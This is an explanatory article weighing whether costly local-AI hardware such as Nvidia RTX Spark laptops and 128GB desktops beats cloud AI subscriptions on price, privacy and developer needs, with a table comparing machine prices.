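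But anyone willing to replace Sonnet 5 with Qwen could also rent Qwen, or a larger open-weight model, in the cloud. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.2, with a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, with a list price of $50, in a web page design test. Most of the saving comes from choosing an open-weight model, which doesn't require buying a $6,000 computer.

Buyers can also rent first to test the models. A few dollars' worth of cloud use would show whether Qwen3.8 27B or gpt-oss-120b is good enough for their work, and if neither is, the machine's speed doesn't matter.

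Most consumers pay by the month instead of by the token. At $20 a month, $6,000 pays for 25 years of a subscription, which usually includes a better model than any laptop can run. Someone who pays $200 a month would spend that much in two and a half years, but people on such plans tend to need the strongest models.

Running AI locally is better value for someone who needs a powerful PC anyway. A 3D artist who buys an RTX Spark laptop with 32GB or more can probably run Qwen3.8 27B on it for the price of the electricity. If the artist pays about $2,600 more for 128GB to fit large scenes, the laptop can also run gpt-oss-120b at no extra cost. Reselling a desktop for $3,000 after three years would halve what it cost its owner, but nobody knows what used ones will sell for.

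### Rising hardware prices

The break-even point has moved further away since 2025 as prices have risen. Digital Matters traced the prices of several machines with 128GB of memory. The Framework Desktop, which has AMD's Strix Halo chip, cost $1,999 at its announcement in February 2025 and $3,449 in October 2026. Minisforum's MS-S1 Max rose from $2,299 to $3,799. Nvidia raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 in February 2026 and blamed memory supply.

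Kampman (2026) reported in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* that by October a new 64GB version started at $4,999, $300 more than the 128GB machine had cost in February.

Cloud prices fell or stayed level. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 to $3 and $15 on September 1 but cancelled the increase. Digital Matters concluded that the case for buying was weaker than a year earlier "but not dead". Expensive memory raises the cost of local AI more than that of cloud AI, because many customers share a cloud server's memory, while a local machine's memory sits idle most of the day.

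### When privacy or a missing connection decides

Some people can't use the cloud at any price. A lawyer may have promised a client that documents won't leave the office, or a clinic's rules may forbid sending patient notes to an outside company. A researcher on a ship may have no usable connection for weeks. These people can only use a local model, so the machine is worth its price if the model's work is worth more to them. If a local model saves one hour a week for a lawyer who earns $100 an hour, a $6,000 machine pays for itself in 60 weeks.

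These buyers still may not need an RTX Spark machine or 128GB of memory. Files stay just as private on a Mac or an AMD desktop, and a 27-billion-parameter model, which needs less memory, may be enough for summarising notes.

A customer with less strict requirements who still doesn't want to send data to a company in China can use DeepSeek v4 Flash through a Western provider, since anyone can host an open-weight model. Wallstreetcn puts the price at about twice what DeepSeek charges, which is still very low. The customer has to trust the provider, but can choose its country and contract terms.

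Another reason to own the weights is that no company can withdraw a model that is already on the owner's drive. The same article reported in June that new US export rules had forced Anthropic to cut off much of the foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Renting an open-weight model gives most of the same protection, because the customer can move to another host.

### What the same memory costs elsewhere

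On November 28, the cheapest 128GB machine in the makers' US stores was GMKtec's EVO-X2, a small desktop with AMD's Strix Halo chip. It cost $3,499.99 with 1TB of storage, according to Voltgrid News. The table shows the 2TB version, which is a fairer comparison with Microsoft's desktop.

| Machine | Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Price | Price per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
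| GMKtec EVO-X2 | AMD Strix Halo | 128GB | 256 | $3,649.99 | $29 |
| ASUS Ascent GX10 | Nvidia GB10 | 128GB | 273 | $5,999, out of stock | $47 |
| Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | RTX Spark | 128GB | about 300 | $5,999.99 | $47 |
| GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 | 192GB | 273 | $6,799 | $35 |
| Dell Creator Edition Desktop | RTX Spark | 128GB | about 300 | $7,590 | $59 |
| Dell Pro Precision | Nvidia GB10 | 128GB | 273 | $7,901 | $62 |
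| Apple Mac Studio | M5 Ultra | 256GB | about 1,200 | $12,300 as tested | $48 |

Microsoft's desktop costs 64% more than the AMD-based EVO-X2 with the same memory and storage, but reads its memory only about 17% faster. For someone who chats with one model at a time, the EVO-X2 is much better value. The extra $2,350 makes more sense for agents and long documents, where Nvidia's faster prompt processing saves time on every job.

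The EVO-X5 Pro costs $800 more than Microsoft's desktop, but it can run a considerably larger model. Its owner can assign up to 160GB of memory to the graphics processor, according to Voltgrid News, so the four-bit version of DeepSeek v4 Flash fits with 18GB to spare.

Apple's Mac Studio costs about the same per gigabyte of memory as Microsoft's desktop and reads that memory four times as fast. It could run Qwen3.8 27B at up to about 73 tokens per second, compared with 18 for RTX Spark. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* compares a Mac Studio with a GB10 desktop. In it, Kampman expected the GB10 to struggle against the Mac's 80-core graphics processor on a test dominated by prompt processing, which is normally Nvidia's strength.

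The tested Apple machine's drawbacks are its total price of $12,300 and its delivery time, which was 13 to 15 weeks in November. The machine also has twice the memory of the RTX Spark machines, so a buyer who needs only 128GB would be paying for unused memory.

The main alternative among laptops is the MacBook Pro. In *NVIDIA RTX Spark Elevates Windows on Arm*, Sag tested RTX Spark against Apple's M5 Max for the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy. The M5 Max led in almost everything except prompt processing and gaming. It generates text faster because its memory is faster. A buyer who wants a laptop for local AI should therefore price a 128GB MacBook Pro before paying about $5,900 for the Surface, unless the work involves Windows programs, CUDA or many long prompts.

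### What CUDA is worth

CUDA adds little for people who only run trained models, because llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio also work on Macs and AMD machines. Raschka compared the DGX Spark with a Mac Mini in *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development* and found that running models in Ollama felt similar on both. The major difference was the DGX Spark's 128GB of memory, which made room for larger models.

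Developers who build or train models have more to gain. Many research programs are written for Nvidia graphics processors, and getting them to run on other hardware can take days or fail. A developer whose finished program will run on Nvidia servers can also test nearly the same code on the laptop. In June, HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Spark vs. Apple M5 Pro* named such developers and some creators as the people who should buy an RTX Spark laptop.

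The $2,350 gap between the Microsoft and GMKtec desktops is roughly the price of having CUDA. If a developer's time is worth $60 an hour, CUDA has to save about 39 hours of work over the life of the machine to justify that price. Someone who tries new research code every week could easily save that much time. Someone who needs CUDA only a few times a year would do better to rent an Nvidia graphics processor in the cloud for those days.

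For 3D artists and video editors, whether one of these laptops is worth the price depends on the programs they use. An artist whose renderer runs only on Nvidia hardware has reason enough to buy one, but a photographer who uses Photoshop gains almost nothing from CUDA.

### Reviewers, analysts and sales

The most enthusiastic case for RTX Spark is more about innovation than about saving money on AI. In *RTX Spark laptops have arrived, aimed at the x86 halo*, Quijano (2026) described it as innovation of a kind that expensive laptops had not seen for a very long time. The "halo" is the prestigious top end of the market, where Intel and AMD have faced little competition on Windows. Hardawar similarly argues that the chip is good for Windows in general. Even if both are right, the first models may not be a good purchase, because a buyer can let others pay for the early versions.

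Sag, who had tested the chip, was more reserved, judging that the graphics processor is the platform's main strength while the main processor lags behind. Sag considers RTX Spark most compelling, for now, as a portable machine for local AI. Udinmwen (2026) surveyed reviews of the Surface Laptop Ultra in *'It's a beast, but not at everything'* and reached much the same conclusion, that a buyer has to be "a big fan of local AI" to justify the price.

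Reviewers recommend the laptops mainly for local AI, which is hard to justify on cost. The laptops therefore suit a fairly small market of developers, people with confidential data, and enthusiasts who enjoy running their own models and don't expect to save money.

Few figures show whether that market is buying. Nvidia and the laptop makers don't appear to have published unit sales or shipments by early December. The strongest sign of demand is from August, when ASUS said the market response had "far exceeded our expectations" (Hunt, 2026, *ASUS laptops with NVIDIA RTX Spark chips are in high demand*). But ASUS said this two months before the launch and was describing interest from retailers, who may order more than they can sell. Machines can also sell out because the manufacturer couldn't get enough memory to build more.

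High prices probably kept some customers away. In June, Tech Times' *NVIDIA RTX Spark Brings Blackwell AI To Windows Laptops This Fall* (2026) reported a leaked Morgan Stanley forecast of prices from $1,799 to $2,899. The cheapest laptops at launch cost about $800 more than the bottom of that range, and the 128GB Surface cost twice as much as the top. According to Sag, Nvidia and its partners plan a cheaper version for 2027, which could suit people who want a thin Windows laptop with good graphics and don't need to run large models.
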